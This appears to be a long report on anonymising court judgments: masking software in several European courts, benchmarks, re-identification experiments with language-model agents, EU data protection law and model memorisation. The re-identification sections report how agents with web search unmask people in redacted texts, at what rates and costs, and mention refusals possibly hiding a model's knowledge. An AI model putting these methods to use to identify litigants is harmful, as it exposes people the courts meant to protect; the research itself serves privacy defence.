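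France relies on automation more than most countries. The Cour de cassation, its highest court for civil and criminal cases, began designing its own masking software in 2019 and has an in-house data science team. Its database held about 1.3 million decisions in 2025, and the working group expected courts eventually to add nearly 2 million a year. The software searches for names, addresses, bank accounts, number plates and several other categories, according to *La numérisation et l’anonymisation des arrêts* (2025), the court's presentation to AHJUCAF, an association of French-speaking supreme courts. Staff use a second program, Label, to reread the most important and most sensitive decisions and a small random sample of the rest.

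Most routine French decisions therefore go online without anyone rereading them. The working group calls the algorithm "très performant" (very effective), but at this scale even a very effective program can expose many people. If it missed a name in one decision in a thousand, that would be 2,000 decisions a year out of 2 million.

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court handles about 7,000 cases a year, few enough for paralegals to review what its program, Anom2, suggests masking. Niklaus and colleagues trained new models for Anom2 on 119,156 rulings that paralegals had already masked. A general multilingual model had a recall of about 84 per cent, while one first trained on Swiss legal texts had a recall of 93 per cent with similar precision.

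The researchers also tried masking every instance of a term in a ruling if the model had found it once. This raised the better model's recall to 95 per cent but lowered its precision from 92 to 83 per cent, because a term masked by mistake was then masked throughout the ruling. These figures compare the models with the paralegals' own work, so they don't show whether the paralegals missed any names.

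### German language models and the human check

Researchers in Erlangen wanted a program accurate enough to remove names from judgments without a clerk. At least five people marked up each judgment and another reviewer settled their disagreements, because any errors left in the markup would go undetected when the program was tested against it. The researchers then fine-tuned language models on the marked-up judgments.

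FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg's final report on the project, *Sachbericht zum Verwendungsnachweis „Automatische Anonymisierung von Gerichtsentscheidungen für E-Justice und Legal-Tech (AnGer)“*, describes a model trained on local courts' tenancy and traffic cases. The model found 99.34 per cent of high-risk passages, such as names and addresses, in similar judgments, but only 95.76 per cent in judgments from a higher court. After further training on higher-court judgments, it found more than 99 per cent in ten of eleven areas of law. The exception was intellectual property, where the model had difficulty with song titles and authors' names.

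Doan Dang and Werner, who worked on the project, call automatic masking of German judgments a solved problem if developers have enough good training data. This seems fair for names. But in their own results, recall was only 53 per cent for indirect identifiers, such as someone's job or the only red house in a village. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because passages that the model found but put in the wrong category also count as missed.

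In May 2026 Bavaria began a project to mask 50,000 decisions with such software and publish them over the coming years, according to Bitkom (2026), a German digital industry association. Central offices at the higher regional courts check the work. Hesse and Baden-Württemberg have used JANO, a program that makes suggestions to staff, since December 2025.

The Bavarian program, ALeKS, uses the Erlangen team's older model, which was trained only on tenancy and traffic judgments, although the project also covers other courts and areas of law. Adrian and Heinrich (2026), in *Unser Prototyp und das Projekt des Bayerischen Justizministeriums ALeKs*, compared the old and new models on 236 general civil judgments containing 5,544 high-risk passages. The old model missed 239 passages and the new one missed 17. At those rates, across 50,000 decisions, the old model would miss about 50,600 passages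 and the new one about 3,600, before anyone checks the results. Adrian and Heinrich belong to the team that built the newer model, so they have an interest in showing its advantage, but the gap is very large.

Bavaria expects its staff to find what the model misses, but Stephanie Evert, a professor on the Erlangen team, doubts that they will. In heise online's *AI anonymization of judgments only makes sense if it surpasses humans*, she argues that people stop paying attention when a program is nearly always right, and that rereading a masked text for one remaining name is monotonous. She would let software work alone, but only on types of judgment where tests have shown it outperforms people.

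Evert's argument is persuasive for routine cases, but less so for the father and daughter, where the difficulty is deciding what to hide. A court could easily test her claim by leaving known names in a sample of masked judgments and counting how many the clerks find.

General chat models can also replace names when instructed to. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) used OpenAI's o1 to summarise 500 US appeal cases and change nearly all the names of people and organisations, because the models it tested had almost certainly been trained on the original judgments. The five-paragraph summaries also leave out many identifying details, but they can't replace the published judgments, and a model that rewrites the text may change facts along with the names.

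### Why 99 per cent can be too low

One visible name is enough to identify someone, so the program has to mask every mention in a judgment. If it masks each mention with probability *p*, independently of the others, it fully masks a judgment with *n* mentions with probability *pⁿ*. At 99 per cent recall, it would fully mask about 82 per cent of judgments with 20 mentions (0.99²⁰). At 95 per cent recall, it would fully mask only 36 per cent of them.

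Real errors are not independent. Evert mentions a witness called Wiese, which is also the German word for "meadow". The program did not recognise it as a name and left it in throughout the judgment. If a judgment names two people ten times each, and the program catches either all or none of each person's mentions, 99 per cent recall leaves about 98 per cent of such judgments fully masked. The average number of missed mentions is the same as with independent errors, but they fall in fewer judgments, where they are much easier to notice.

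In the Bavarian comparison, the new model's 17 misses could affect at most 17 of the 236 judgments, or 7 per cent. That would be too many for judgments about sexual violence, though many clerks may do worse.

### The Text Anonymization Benchmark

Most tests of masking software only count the names it finds. In *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022) tried to test whether the software hides a person's identity. They used 1,268 judgments in English from the European Court of Human Rights.

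Twelve law students spent about 800 hours marking up the introductions and the facts. Each student received a judgment and the name of one person to protect, usually the applicant. The student marked every phrase containing personal information, including dates, places and jobs, and chose one of three labels for it:

- a **direct identifier**, such as a full name or case number, which reveals the person by itself;
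- an **indirect identifier**, such as a birth date or employer, if an outsider might know it;
- no need to mask.

The students also flagged sensitive details, such as illnesses, and linked different names for the same person or thing. They reviewed one another's work on some of the judgments and, when in doubt, searched the web to see whether they could still identify the person. Of about 155,000 marked phrases, 4 per cent were direct identifiers and 63 per cent were indirect ones, so a program that hides only direct identifiers would leave most of the identifying details in place.

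Pilán and colleagues calculate recall separately for direct and indirect identifiers. They count a person, place or date as hidden only if the program masks every mention of it. A program that masks three of four mentions of "Halvick" scores 75 per cent on ordinary recall but zero for that name on this measure.

There is often more than one good way to mask a text, so the benchmark keeps each student's choices. If one student masks "British" and another masks "researcher", a program that masks only "British" scores one out of two.

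Precision is the share of masked words that the students also masked, with informative words given more weight. A language model estimates the probability *p* of each masked word from the rest of the text, and the word's weight is −log *p*. Needlessly masking "microbiologist" therefore lowers precision much more than needlessly masking "the".

The table gives results on the benchmark's test cases.

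| Program | Direct identifiers hidden | Indirect identifiers hidden | Weighted precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| General name finder | 94% | 87% | 52% |
| Microsoft Presidio, default settings | 46% | 76% | 79% |
| Longformer, a language model trained on the benchmark | 100% | 92% | 85% |

Presidio, a tool made to protect privacy, did badly on direct identifiers because it missed every case number. The general name finder caught the case numbers only because it masks long numbers of any kind, but it also masked a lot of harmless text.

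During training, the researchers penalised Longformer ten times as heavily for failing to mask text as for masking it needlessly. When they penalised both errors equally, weighted precision on a separate set of cases rose from 81 to 93 per cent, but the share of indirect identifiers hidden fell from 94 to 85 per cent. A court has to choose between hiding more identifiers and masking less text needlessly.

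The students protected one person per judgment and masked details about others only if those details pointed to that person. A program could therefore get a perfect score on Halvick's judgment and still leave in Tom Ardley's name and his treatment for alcohol dependence. The students also disagreed about what to mask, particularly indirect identifiers.

The benchmark itself reduces privacy, because anyone can download it with the names intact. Pilán and colleagues say the applicants consented to publication, but the court only tells applicants that its documents are public unless they ask for anonymity. The Erlangen researchers replaced the identifying details in their judgments with realistic invented ones, which let them use the texts outside a secure room.

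### Learning from courts' own decisions

Marking up judgments by hand is expensive, but courts have already made many decisions about whom to name. Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to learn from these decisions in *Pile of Law*, a dataset of about 256 gigabytes of English-language legal and administrative text from 35 sources, most of it American. They noted that the papers describing several major language models, including GPT-3, reported no filter for private information. They suggested that developers follow American court rules as a minimum, which would mean removing children's names, birth dates and account numbers.

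The researchers then tested whether a model could learn the less obvious rules. The US Board of Immigration Appeals publishes some decisions with the applicant's full name and others with initials. The researchers hid the words referring to the applicant and trained a small model to predict, from one paragraph, whether the Board had used initials. The model scored about 80 per cent on a measure that combines precision and recall.

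To see what the model had learned, the researchers gave it short biographies of unrelated people with one sentence added to each. Mentioning that the person was seeking asylum or had survived torture made the model more likely to recommend a pseudonym, while mentioning a criminal offence made it less likely. This matches federal rules, which protect information about asylum claims but allow disclosure in connection with criminal proceedings.

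A second experiment used about 500 paragraphs in which an American court had called someone "Jane Doe" or "Jane Roe". The researchers replaced the pseudonym with 100 randomly chosen names and compared the probabilities a model assigned to the different versions. A model trained on the Pile of Law favoured the pseudonym over the names by a wider margin than a standard model did. It also assigned "Jane Doe" a slightly higher probability than the standard model did in texts that needed no pseudonym, but this explained only part of the difference.

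These experiments show that a model can learn some of the reasons why courts hide names. But a model that scores 80 per cent is far too unreliable to decide alone whether to name a refugee. It would also copy the courts' inconsistencies, which Henderson and colleagues acknowledge, and follow American practice, which names people much too openly for a German court.

The Swiss researchers applied the same idea a year later, using paralegals' past masking as training data. Their task was easier because one court's staff had done the masking under one set of rules. The Erlangen team paid for new annotations instead and achieved higher recall, although the two projects measured different things. Past masking seems a good source of cheap training examples, but a court that wants to publish without human checks needs more reliable annotations.

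### What masking costs

Masking names can hide which cases involve the same party, such as those brought by one landlord. Using the same code for a party in every case preserves that link, but anyone who identifies "Person 417" in one case can then find that person in all the others. These codes are therefore safer for companies than for private individuals.

Removing names can also hide evidence of bias. Researchers who want to know whether judges treat people with foreign names differently need the names, or at least a record of what the names suggest about ethnicity. Masking a claimant's nationality or job removes more of the evidence. A court could add a general label before deleting the name, but someone would have to guess the person's ethnicity, which is also sensitive information.

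Some names help hold people to account. Henderson and colleagues ran a tool built for medical records on the decisions of two American agencies that assess disabilities. It found doctors' names in about 26 per cent of the decisions on injured federal employees, but in only 0.36 per cent of those on veterans. The researchers link the difference to the greater public interest in doctors' conduct in workers' compensation, where fraud is more common. A program that applied the rules for medical records everywhere would remove those doctors' names.

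Masked precedents are also harder to read. A reader can follow a dispute between A. and B., but may get lost when C.'s insurer sues D. over a car that E. sold to F. Removing dates makes it hard to tell whether someone missed a deadline. Labels such as "the landlord" are easier to follow than letters, though they may reveal a little more.

Masking names seems to do little harm to models on at least one common task. In 2019 a team including Chalkidis and Aletras trained models to predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, first on the original text and then on a version where software had replaced names and places with labels. The scores were only slightly lower on the masked version. Removing the titles of leading cases would probably do more harm to the performance of a drafting assistant like Fennick Legal's.

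## Identifying people in anonymised judgments

A person can still be identifiable after a court has masked every name in a judgment, because the remaining facts may fit only them. Researchers use the term "re-identification" for working out who that person is. Re-identification matters most in countries that mask names by default, where people in a case have reason to expect that strangers won't learn who they are.

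### How details narrow the field

In an invented country of 8 million people, a court publishes its ruling on a claim by "A." against her accident insurer. The court has masked her name, address and date of birth but kept the details below.

| Detail in the ruling | People who still fit |
|---|---|
| A. lives in the country | 8,000,000 |
| She is a woman | 4,000,000 |
| She works as a vet | 2,000 |
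| Her practice is in the Orlen valley | 40 |
| She was in her fifties | 10 |
| A horse kicked her and broke her hip in May 2019 | 1 |

Each detail rules out the candidates who don't fit it. If there are *N* people at the start and the shares who fit each successive detail are *f₁* to *fₖ*, then *N* × *f₁* × … × *fₖ* people remain. A.'s job cuts the number of candidates 2,000-fold, as much as the valley, her age and the accident combined. Each share is a proportion of the people left at that step, so national percentages can mislead. For example, vets are more common in farming valleys than in cities.

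Slides by FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg (2026) on masking German judgments describe anonymising as the reverse of identification, because it enlarges the set of people the details could describe. If the court wrote "a self-employed woman in the east of the country", thousands of people would fit again. But the court can hardly omit that A. was riding a horse if the insurer's defence is that she was riding for pleasure. Evert (2025), in *Deanonymisation risk of unstructured text*, accepts that fully automatic masking has to cover such details as well as names, though her team's software still finds them much less reliably than names.

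A reader may know that only one person fits the details in a ruling and still not know her name. A farmer who saw the ambulance already knows it, but a stranger can find it by linkage, which means combining the ruling with another source, such as a register of vets or a newspaper report of the accident. (David Webb's Hong Kong directory restored a masked name through such a link.) If the newspaper report was in a language model's training data, the model might supply the name without searching. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide for industry and public authorities, warned that the places, companies and reference numbers left in masked court decisions might be enough for a model to identify people, with much less work than a human would need.

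### The Swiss drug-price appeals

Kerstin Vokinger and Urs Mühlematter showed in 2019 that linkage can identify pharmaceutical companies that went to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court over the prices the health office set for medicines, as well as the medicines involved. They collected all 122,218 of the court's decisions available online from 2000 to 2018, together with decisions from the Federal Administrative Court and the health office, according to beSpacific's *Study finds Big Data eliminates confidentiality in court judgements*. They then used software to match medical terms in the rulings with terms in public sources. Kettiger (2022), in *Stand der Anonymisierung von Gerichtsurteilen in der Schweiz*, gives their success rate as 84 per cent.

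The headline about eliminating confidentiality greatly overstated the result. The 84 per cent refers only to the drug-price appeals, not to the 122,218 decisions the researchers searched. The parties to those appeals were also companies that were unusually easy to identify. A ruling on the price of a medicine has to discuss what the medicine treats and how it compares with others, and often only one company sells it. Companies also have extensive public records in registers and price lists, while someone suing over a broken hip may have none.

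*Anonymity at Risk* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) describes a similar project that also identified companies, by matching project numbers in Swiss rulings on public contracts with a public database of tenders. Each method depended on one type of case and one matching database, so neither would work on a divorce or assault case.

### The 2023 test on private individuals

Nyffenegger and colleagues asked whether language models could do the same to people, in any type of case. They worked with the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, because only the court knew the right answers. They built three collections:

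- **Court rulings:** 7,673 masked decisions from 2019. Nobody knew how many of the people in them a reader could identify at all.
- **Rulings with news reports:** seven decisions in which the researchers had already identified the person by hand. They collected about 100 newspaper articles for each and mixed in 1,000 unrelated ones.
- **Wikipedia:** 10,000 biographies with the subject's name masked and the sentences reworded, so that a model couldn't simply recognise the text.

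The main measure, the partial name match score, was the share of texts for which at least one of up to five guesses contained part of the right name. It is lenient, since "Max Orwell" counts as a match for "George Orwell". A stricter score weighted this measure at 0.35 and a correct surname at 0.65. The researchers also counted the letter changes needed to turn the best guess into the real name.

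On Wikipedia, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 0.71 on the partial match and 0.65 on the stricter score. GPT-3.5 scored 0.52 and 0.46, and the best of the smaller models scored about 0.37 and 0.31. Larger versions of a model generally did better, although on average the gains slowed beyond about 3 billion parameters. Longer extracts helped a lot up to about 2,000 characters and little after that. Models trained to follow instructions did much better than those without that training because they followed the instruction to produce a name.

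Two small models trained on Swiss legal text identified only one person in the 7,673 court rulings. Most of their other answers were blanks, single letters or words copied from the ruling. Nyffenegger and colleagues concluded that, "for now", the risk of identification was "minimal in the vast majority of cases".

The test was weaker than that conclusion suggests. The two successful models had only 561 million parameters each, and larger models had done better on Wikipedia. The researchers tried GPT-4 on just 50 rulings, and it mostly answered that it didn't know or that the text did not contain the person. OpenAI had probably trained it to avoid naming people or guessing, so its answers reveal little about its ability to identify them. The Wikipedia results, however, overstate the danger, because the researchers chose long biographies, which tend to describe well-known people, and the models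 had almost certainly trained on Wikipedia.

The clearest evidence of risk came from the seven hand-picked rulings. No model could identify anyone in them from its own knowledge. When a search component supplied the most relevant passages from the newspaper articles, GPT-4 identified five of the seven people and GPT-3.5 identified four, though each gave a full name only once. Seven cases are far too few for a reliable rate, and the researchers had picked cases that they knew they could solve.

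### Models that can search

Later research has concentrated on outside information. In *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) built a program that tries to restore masked words in judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. It looks for related documents, has a language model guess what each mask hides, and puts the guess into the text before moving to the next mask. They tested it on 127 judgments from the Text Anonymization Benchmark and varied how much the program could look up.

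At one level, the researchers gave the program 28,569 summaries, reports and notices from the same court, plus three artificial articles about each case. For 64.5 per cent of the masks, the hidden words appeared in the 100 documents that the program ranked as most relevant. At the highest level, the researchers also gave it the original judgments, which included the names.

Their follow-up, *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025), used a model that reasons before it answers. With only summaries and reports, the model restored about 7 per cent of direct identifiers, such as names and case numbers, and 16 per cent of indirect ones. With the original judgments, those figures rose to about 80 per cent and 55 per cent.

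Giving the program the originals resembles what happens when a court masks a judgment years after publishing it and the old copies are still online. The lower figures are a better guide for rulings masked before anyone has seen them. They count restored phrases, not identified people, so a program could restore a town and a date without identifying the applicant. The model was also small, with 4 billion parameters, and could not search the live web.

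In 2026 two teams used the open web to test agents, which are models that carry out a series of steps themselves. For *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) collected the comments of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their profiles to their real identities. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then asked an agent to identify each user. It correctly named 226 of them, or 67 per cent, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

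The researchers acknowledge that people who link to their own professional profiles are easier to find than people who are trying to hide. They also tested the agent on 33 partly redacted interviews with scientists about their past research. It correctly identified nine of the scientists, as far as the team could tell from checking the matches by hand.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) compared 15 combinations of models and settings, using interview transcripts whose subjects' identities they knew. Models that anyone can download identified 15 to 28 per cent of the subjects without searching. When a search brought up the right person, the agent recognised them more than 88 per cent of the time. Masking names and similar details did not help much, and at least one agent still identified the subject in 85.3 per cent of a sample.

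Wen and Li also found that telling a model to respect privacy could stop it from naming anyone, even when it had found the person. Some combinations named nobody correctly, although their searches had turned up the subject in up to 62 per cent of transcripts. GPT-4's refusals in the Swiss test may similarly have concealed knowledge of who people were.

| Study | Text | Outside information | Result |
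|---|---|---|---|
| Vokinger and Mühlematter | Swiss drug-price rulings | Public databases | 84% of cases, all involving companies |
| Nyffenegger and colleagues | 7,673 Swiss rulings | None | One person |
| Nyffenegger and colleagues | 7 selected Swiss rulings | Newspaper articles | 5 people |
| Charpentier and Lison | 127 human rights judgments | Summaries and reports | About 7% of direct identifiers |
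| Charpentier and Lison | 127 human rights judgments | The original judgments too | About 80% of direct identifiers |
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 forum profiles | Live web | 67% of people |
| Wen and Li | Interview transcripts | None | 15–28% of people |

The 2023 conclusion of minimal risk no longer holds in general. It still fairly describes small models working from a ruling alone, and *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) repeated the conclusion. But anyone can now use a much stronger model that searches the web, and the Swiss test does not show that masked rulings are safe from such a model.

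The results for forum users and interviewees don't show how often people in judgments can be identified either. A scientist who describes her research has usually published papers that match the description, whereas a tenant who lost a dispute over a deposit may appear nowhere online. But judgments contain exact dates and carefully checked facts, which forum comments often lack. The danger is probably greatest in cases where newspapers named the people involved, especially serious crimes. If nobody wrote about A.'s accident, an agent has little to find, and her neighbours are still the people most likely to recognise her.

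The cost of identifying people matters as much as accuracy. Lermen and colleagues point out that their agents use the same clues as a skilled investigator and mainly save time. At their prices, trying to identify one person in each of 50,000 masked judgments would cost $50,000 to $200,000. A data broker could afford that, and a landlord curious about one applicant would pay $1 to $4.

### When masked text is personal data

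EU data protection law covers a masked judgment if someone could identify the person by "means reasonably likely to be used", given factors such as cost, time and available technology. The risk of identification does not have to be zero for the judgment to fall outside the law. Under the case law of the Court of Justice, a means does not count if the risk is insignificant in practice because the law forbids identification or because it would take disproportionate effort.

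For years, lawyers disagreed about whose ability to identify a person determines whether a text is personal data. In September 2025, in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the view that a text with codes in place of names is personal data for everyone as long as anyone holds the key.

The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a collapsed Spanish bank. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte with a code in place of each commenter's name. Only the Board could connect the codes to people. Some commenters complained that the Board had not told them Deloitte would receive their comments, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them.

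The Court held that the comments remained personal data for the Board but might not be for Deloitte, provided Deloitte could neither undo the masking nor work out who wrote them in another way, such as by checking the comments against other information. The Supervisor had warned that this approach would let organisations escape the law by passing coded data to outsiders. The Court answered that if a later recipient could reasonably identify the people, the data would be personal for that transfer and for whatever the recipient did next. It added that a duty such as informing people makes no sense for a company that cannot identify them.

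The Board still had to tell people about Deloitte, because that duty arose when it collected the comments and knew who had written them. The Court set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back (press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). The ruling interprets the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but the Court reads that regulation and the GDPR in the same way. The Commission's original Digital Omnibus proposal would have written a similar test into the GDPR.

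The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) turn the ruling into a method. They are still a draft, and the consultation on them closed on 30 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on draft guidelines on anonymisation*. Under the draft, whoever anonymises a text first asks for whom it is supposed to be anonymous, then checks three criteria:

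- **No Record Isolation:** no combination of details in the data is unique to one person.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can match a person's details with information about the same person elsewhere.
- **No Inference:** nobody can use the data to learn something about a particular person that affects their rights or interests and that general knowledge would not have revealed.

Data that meet all three criteria count as anonymous. Data that fail one need further analysis, which must take into account what the relevant people could realistically do. A.'s ruling fails the first criterion because only one vet in the valley broke her hip that way, and an article about the accident would make it fail the second.

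According to the EDPB's draft, a data holder shouldn't rely on others having no motive to identify people, because motives change and people also identify others by accident. A contract that forbids re-identification is a weaker safeguard than a law that does, and even a law may not be enough if there is evidence that people ignore it. The EDPB also expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of identifying people, and recommends reassessing old data periodically.

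### A court, a dataset maker and a model developer

The court that decided A.'s case keeps the original, so the masked ruling remains personal data for the court. Whether it is also personal data for its readers is a separate question. In an earlier case about a press release that described someone without naming them, the Court of Justice asked whether the public could identify the person using the internet. The draft guidelines add that the readers of such a release include investigative journalists, who are better at identifying people than most readers. A masked judgment on a public website can reach the same readers, as well as A.'s neighbours.

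If they can identify her, the court is publishing personal data. This doesn't make publication unlawful, because a court may have a legal duty to publish and good reasons for including the details. But under the draft, the court should not call the ruling "anonymous".

Suppose a university then downloads 50,000 masked rulings to build a dataset. Like Deloitte, it has no key, but it has long accounts of people's lives and access to the web, whereas Deloitte received short comments on a bank valuation through a secure server. The university would probably fail the Court's second condition for at least some of the rulings. Under the draft, a dataset is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for everyone in it. Otherwise, the university has to treat the whole dataset as containing personal data, unless it handles the exposed rulings separately.

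At the rate in the 2023 Swiss test, one person in 7,673 rulings, a model could name six or seven people in such a dataset. The dataset might still count as anonymous. In one of the draft's examples, a technique correctly infers one employee's salary but nobody can tell which guess was right, so the draft concludes that the technique is not effective enough to count. The Swiss test was similar, because only the court could confirm the correct name. An agent that is right nine times out of ten, as with the forum users, is very different, because its user has good reason to believe the answer.

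The university would have a better case if it let researchers work on the rulings only inside a secure system with no web access. If it puts the dataset online, it has to consider everyone who might download it. It also can't pass the responsibility back to the court, and Grob (2024) reaches the same view under Swiss law in *Anonymisierung von Urteilen in Sekundärdatenbanken*.

Suppose a company trains a model on the dataset. The EDPB treats a model as a possible source of inferences about people, which users can obtain by giving it some facts and asking for more. A user might ask how badly the vet in the Orlen valley was hurt. The draft suggests comparing the answer with that of a second model trained on the same data without A.'s ruling. If only the first model's answer includes a broken hip, that answer depends on her data, and the first model fails the No Inference criterion. If both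 answers are that vets who treat horses often break bones, they reflect general knowledge and don't count against either model.

Few developers would train a large model twice to settle a question about one vet. Under the draft, they can also show in other ways that an answer could have come from general knowledge, though this is harder for a specific injury than for a common one.

If the company's product can search the web, even a model that learned nothing about A. could read her ruling, find the newspaper report and give the user her name. The company would then probably be processing personal data when it produced the answer, however well it had cleaned its training data. It could reduce the risk by blocking requests to identify people in masked judgments. Wen and Li's results suggest the company should check what the agent finds as well as its answers.

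### Does fear keep judgments offline?

Nyffenegger and colleagues hoped that testing would give courts the confidence to publish more judgments. They note that few German rulings are published, and suspect that courts hold back partly because they fear liability for poor masking. They cite Tania Munz's argument that the Swiss state might have to compensate people exposed by a badly masked judgment. Exaggerated fears of liability do harm, because people cannot use unpublished judgments to check the courts or find precedents.

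It is unclear how much of courts' reluctance to publish judgments comes from fear of re-identification. Hürlimann and Kettiger, in *Anonymisierung von Urteilen*, write that courts often say they don't publish because of the work of masking, and Doan Dang and Werner also blame the cost. Fear can add to that cost, because a court that is afraid of mistakes will spend longer checking for them. But if cost is the main obstacle, better software would increase publication more than reassurance about re-identification would.

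Testing may also have the opposite effect from the one the researchers hoped for, because the results from 2025 and 2026 give a nervous court more reason to withhold judgments than it had in 2023. The better argument for publishing is that a small risk can be worth taking. English courts publish most parties' full names, which exposes people much more than publishing an anonymised judgment that a determined stranger might decode.

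That argument is persuasive for a dispute over a rental deposit, but much less so for a child abuse case, where a single identification could cause lasting harm and the people who bear the risk are not the ones who benefit from publication. Over about ten years, at least 18 people in Switzerland asked to change their names after media reports identified them as convicted offenders. Withholding the judgments would not have helped them, since the reports came from journalists, but their requests show how badly being identified can affect someone.

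Courts could publish routine civil rulings after ordinary masking but test sensitive ones before publication, as Nyffenegger and colleagues urged. A useful test today would need a strong model with web search. The court would have to run it without sending the unpublished judgment to an outside company, and even the search terms could reveal details of the case. A ruling that passes in 2026 may still fail a few years later.

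## What a trained model keeps about named people, and whether it can be removed

An online database stores a judgment as a document, so deleting the document deletes the names in it. A trained language model stores only parameters, and whether they retain anything about a particular person depends largely on how often that person appeared in the training text.

### How a model retains a name

Marek Toller, the invented bus driver, was convicted of assault, and an appeal court later quashed the conviction. Suppose a model's training texts include his trial judgment. The training program splits the texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the model gives "assault" a low probability after "convicted Marek Toller of", the program slightly adjusts a huge number of parameters to raise that probability. No single parameter stands for Toller, and each one also affects predictions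 about many other subjects.

One adjustment has little effect, and training on other text can undo it, but the adjustments add up if the same fact comes up hundreds of times. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, summarise earlier research finding that memorisation increases with model size, the number of repetitions and the amount of surrounding text in the prompt. They cite estimates that models memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent of their training data word for word.

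A correct completion is also much better evidence of memorisation when the text is distinctive. A model can complete "the appeal is dismissed with" with "costs" without having retained any particular judgment, but it can't work out from general patterns that a driver called Toller hit a passenger. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, cites research suggesting that models are more likely to memorise rare sequences word for word, especially those with little context.

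Text that comes later in training can also affect what can be extracted from a model. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) compared email addresses with the same first name and found that sharing fragments with later training text was a strong predictor of which ones became extractable. A later judgment about someone with a similar name might make an older one easier to extract, although the experiment covered only email addresses.

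### Testing for memorisation

Researchers usually give a model the start of a training passage and see whether it produces the rest. The probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 to the four tokens of a verdict, it will produce the whole verdict about 32 per cent of the time.

A correct continuation doesn't prove memorisation on its own, because a good model can produce text it was never trained on. One method searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, used it to make Llama 2 produce a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The method also worked on a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

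Their own test compares each suspect passage with similar passages that cannot have been in the training data. For a judgment, these controls could be rulings that the same court published after training ended. If there are *N* controls, and the model produces *k* of them at least as easily as the suspect passage, then

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*N* + 1).

If none of 99 controls scores as well as the suspect passage, *p* is 1 in 100. A researcher who accepts a false alarm rate of 1 per cent can then say that the model memorised the passage. The controls must be comparable to the passage and new to the model. A ruling about a crime that newspapers covered before training ended would be a poor control.

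Tests for memorisation produce the most false alarms on short passages. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on Wikipedia. It correctly continued 7.54 per cent of training passages for ten tokens, but the false-alarm rate they calculated from passages new to the model was 1.84 per cent, about a quarter as high. A name and an offence may take up only about ten tokens, so comparison with new passages is more important for a claim that a chatbot has memorised someone's conviction than for a claim that it has memorised a page of a novel.

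Cooper and colleagues call a passage **extractable** if its probability is too high for general predictability to explain and a user would almost certainly obtain it within a realistic number of attempts. A passage with a 1 per cent chance per attempt could meet the second condition, because 500 attempts would have a more than 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of producing it at least once. By contrast, in one test on books with Llama 3.1 70B, a probability just above 10⁻²⁷ was enough to indicate memorisation of a 50-token passage, but nobody could query a model often enough to obtain a passage with that probability.

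The test can't show that a model is free of someone's data. If a passage fails, another prompt might still bring it out.

### What researchers have measured

No published study appears to measure what large general-purpose models retain about ordinary litigants. The nearest evidence comes from studies of volunteers, people listed in public databases, contact details and a few collections of court cases.

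Staufer tested 15 models on 200 people listed in Wikidata, a public database related to Wikipedia. Half had a large web presence and half a small one. For each of five basic facts about a person, such as occupation or birthplace, Staufer checked whether the true answer scored higher than 100 false ones. Staufer corrected the scores for answers that would score high for anybody, or for anybody with a similar name.

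An 8-billion-parameter Llama model ranked the true answer first in 38.8 per cent of tests on well-known people and 22.4 per cent of tests on lesser-known ones. Larger models did not always do better. The smallest model scored only about 4 per cent on lesser-known people, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored slightly lower than the 8-billion one. Even the lesser-known people had Wikidata entries, but Nora Halvick, the warehouse supervisor with the injury claim, would not have one.

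In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) had 303 ordinary EU residents check what OpenAI's GPT-4o produced about them. The model was at least 60 per cent accurate on 11 of 50 attributes, including hair colour, languages and sexual orientation. Much of this accuracy could come from guessing, since a name often suggests a person's sex and country, and "heterosexual" is right for most people. Staufer and Morehouse point out that accuracy stayed high for less common traits such as blue eyes, but a name can reveal that someone comes from northern Europe, where blue eyes are common. Even so, 72 per cent of participants wanted control over what models associate with their names.

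Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, give more reason to suspect guesswork. They tested models of up to 13 billion parameters on email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. Given the 100 tokens before each email address in the training data, the largest model completed 1.08 per cent of the addresses. In the successful cases, the prompt already contained most of the address, often because it included the person's name. When they excluded prompts with such clues, the success rate fell almost to zero.

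That is reassuring about a phone number that appears in a single judgment. It is weaker evidence about a widely reported conviction, because newspapers repeat convictions far more often than phone numbers. The models were also small by 2026 standards.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on judgments. It inserted European Court of Human Rights cases, invented biographies, book passages and other texts into training data up to 256 times, then trained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The risk of memorisation depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the training data. For example, a password that appeared once was easier to extract from a model trained on 100 billion tokens than from one trained on 500 billion. Models could also forget texts that appeared only early in training.

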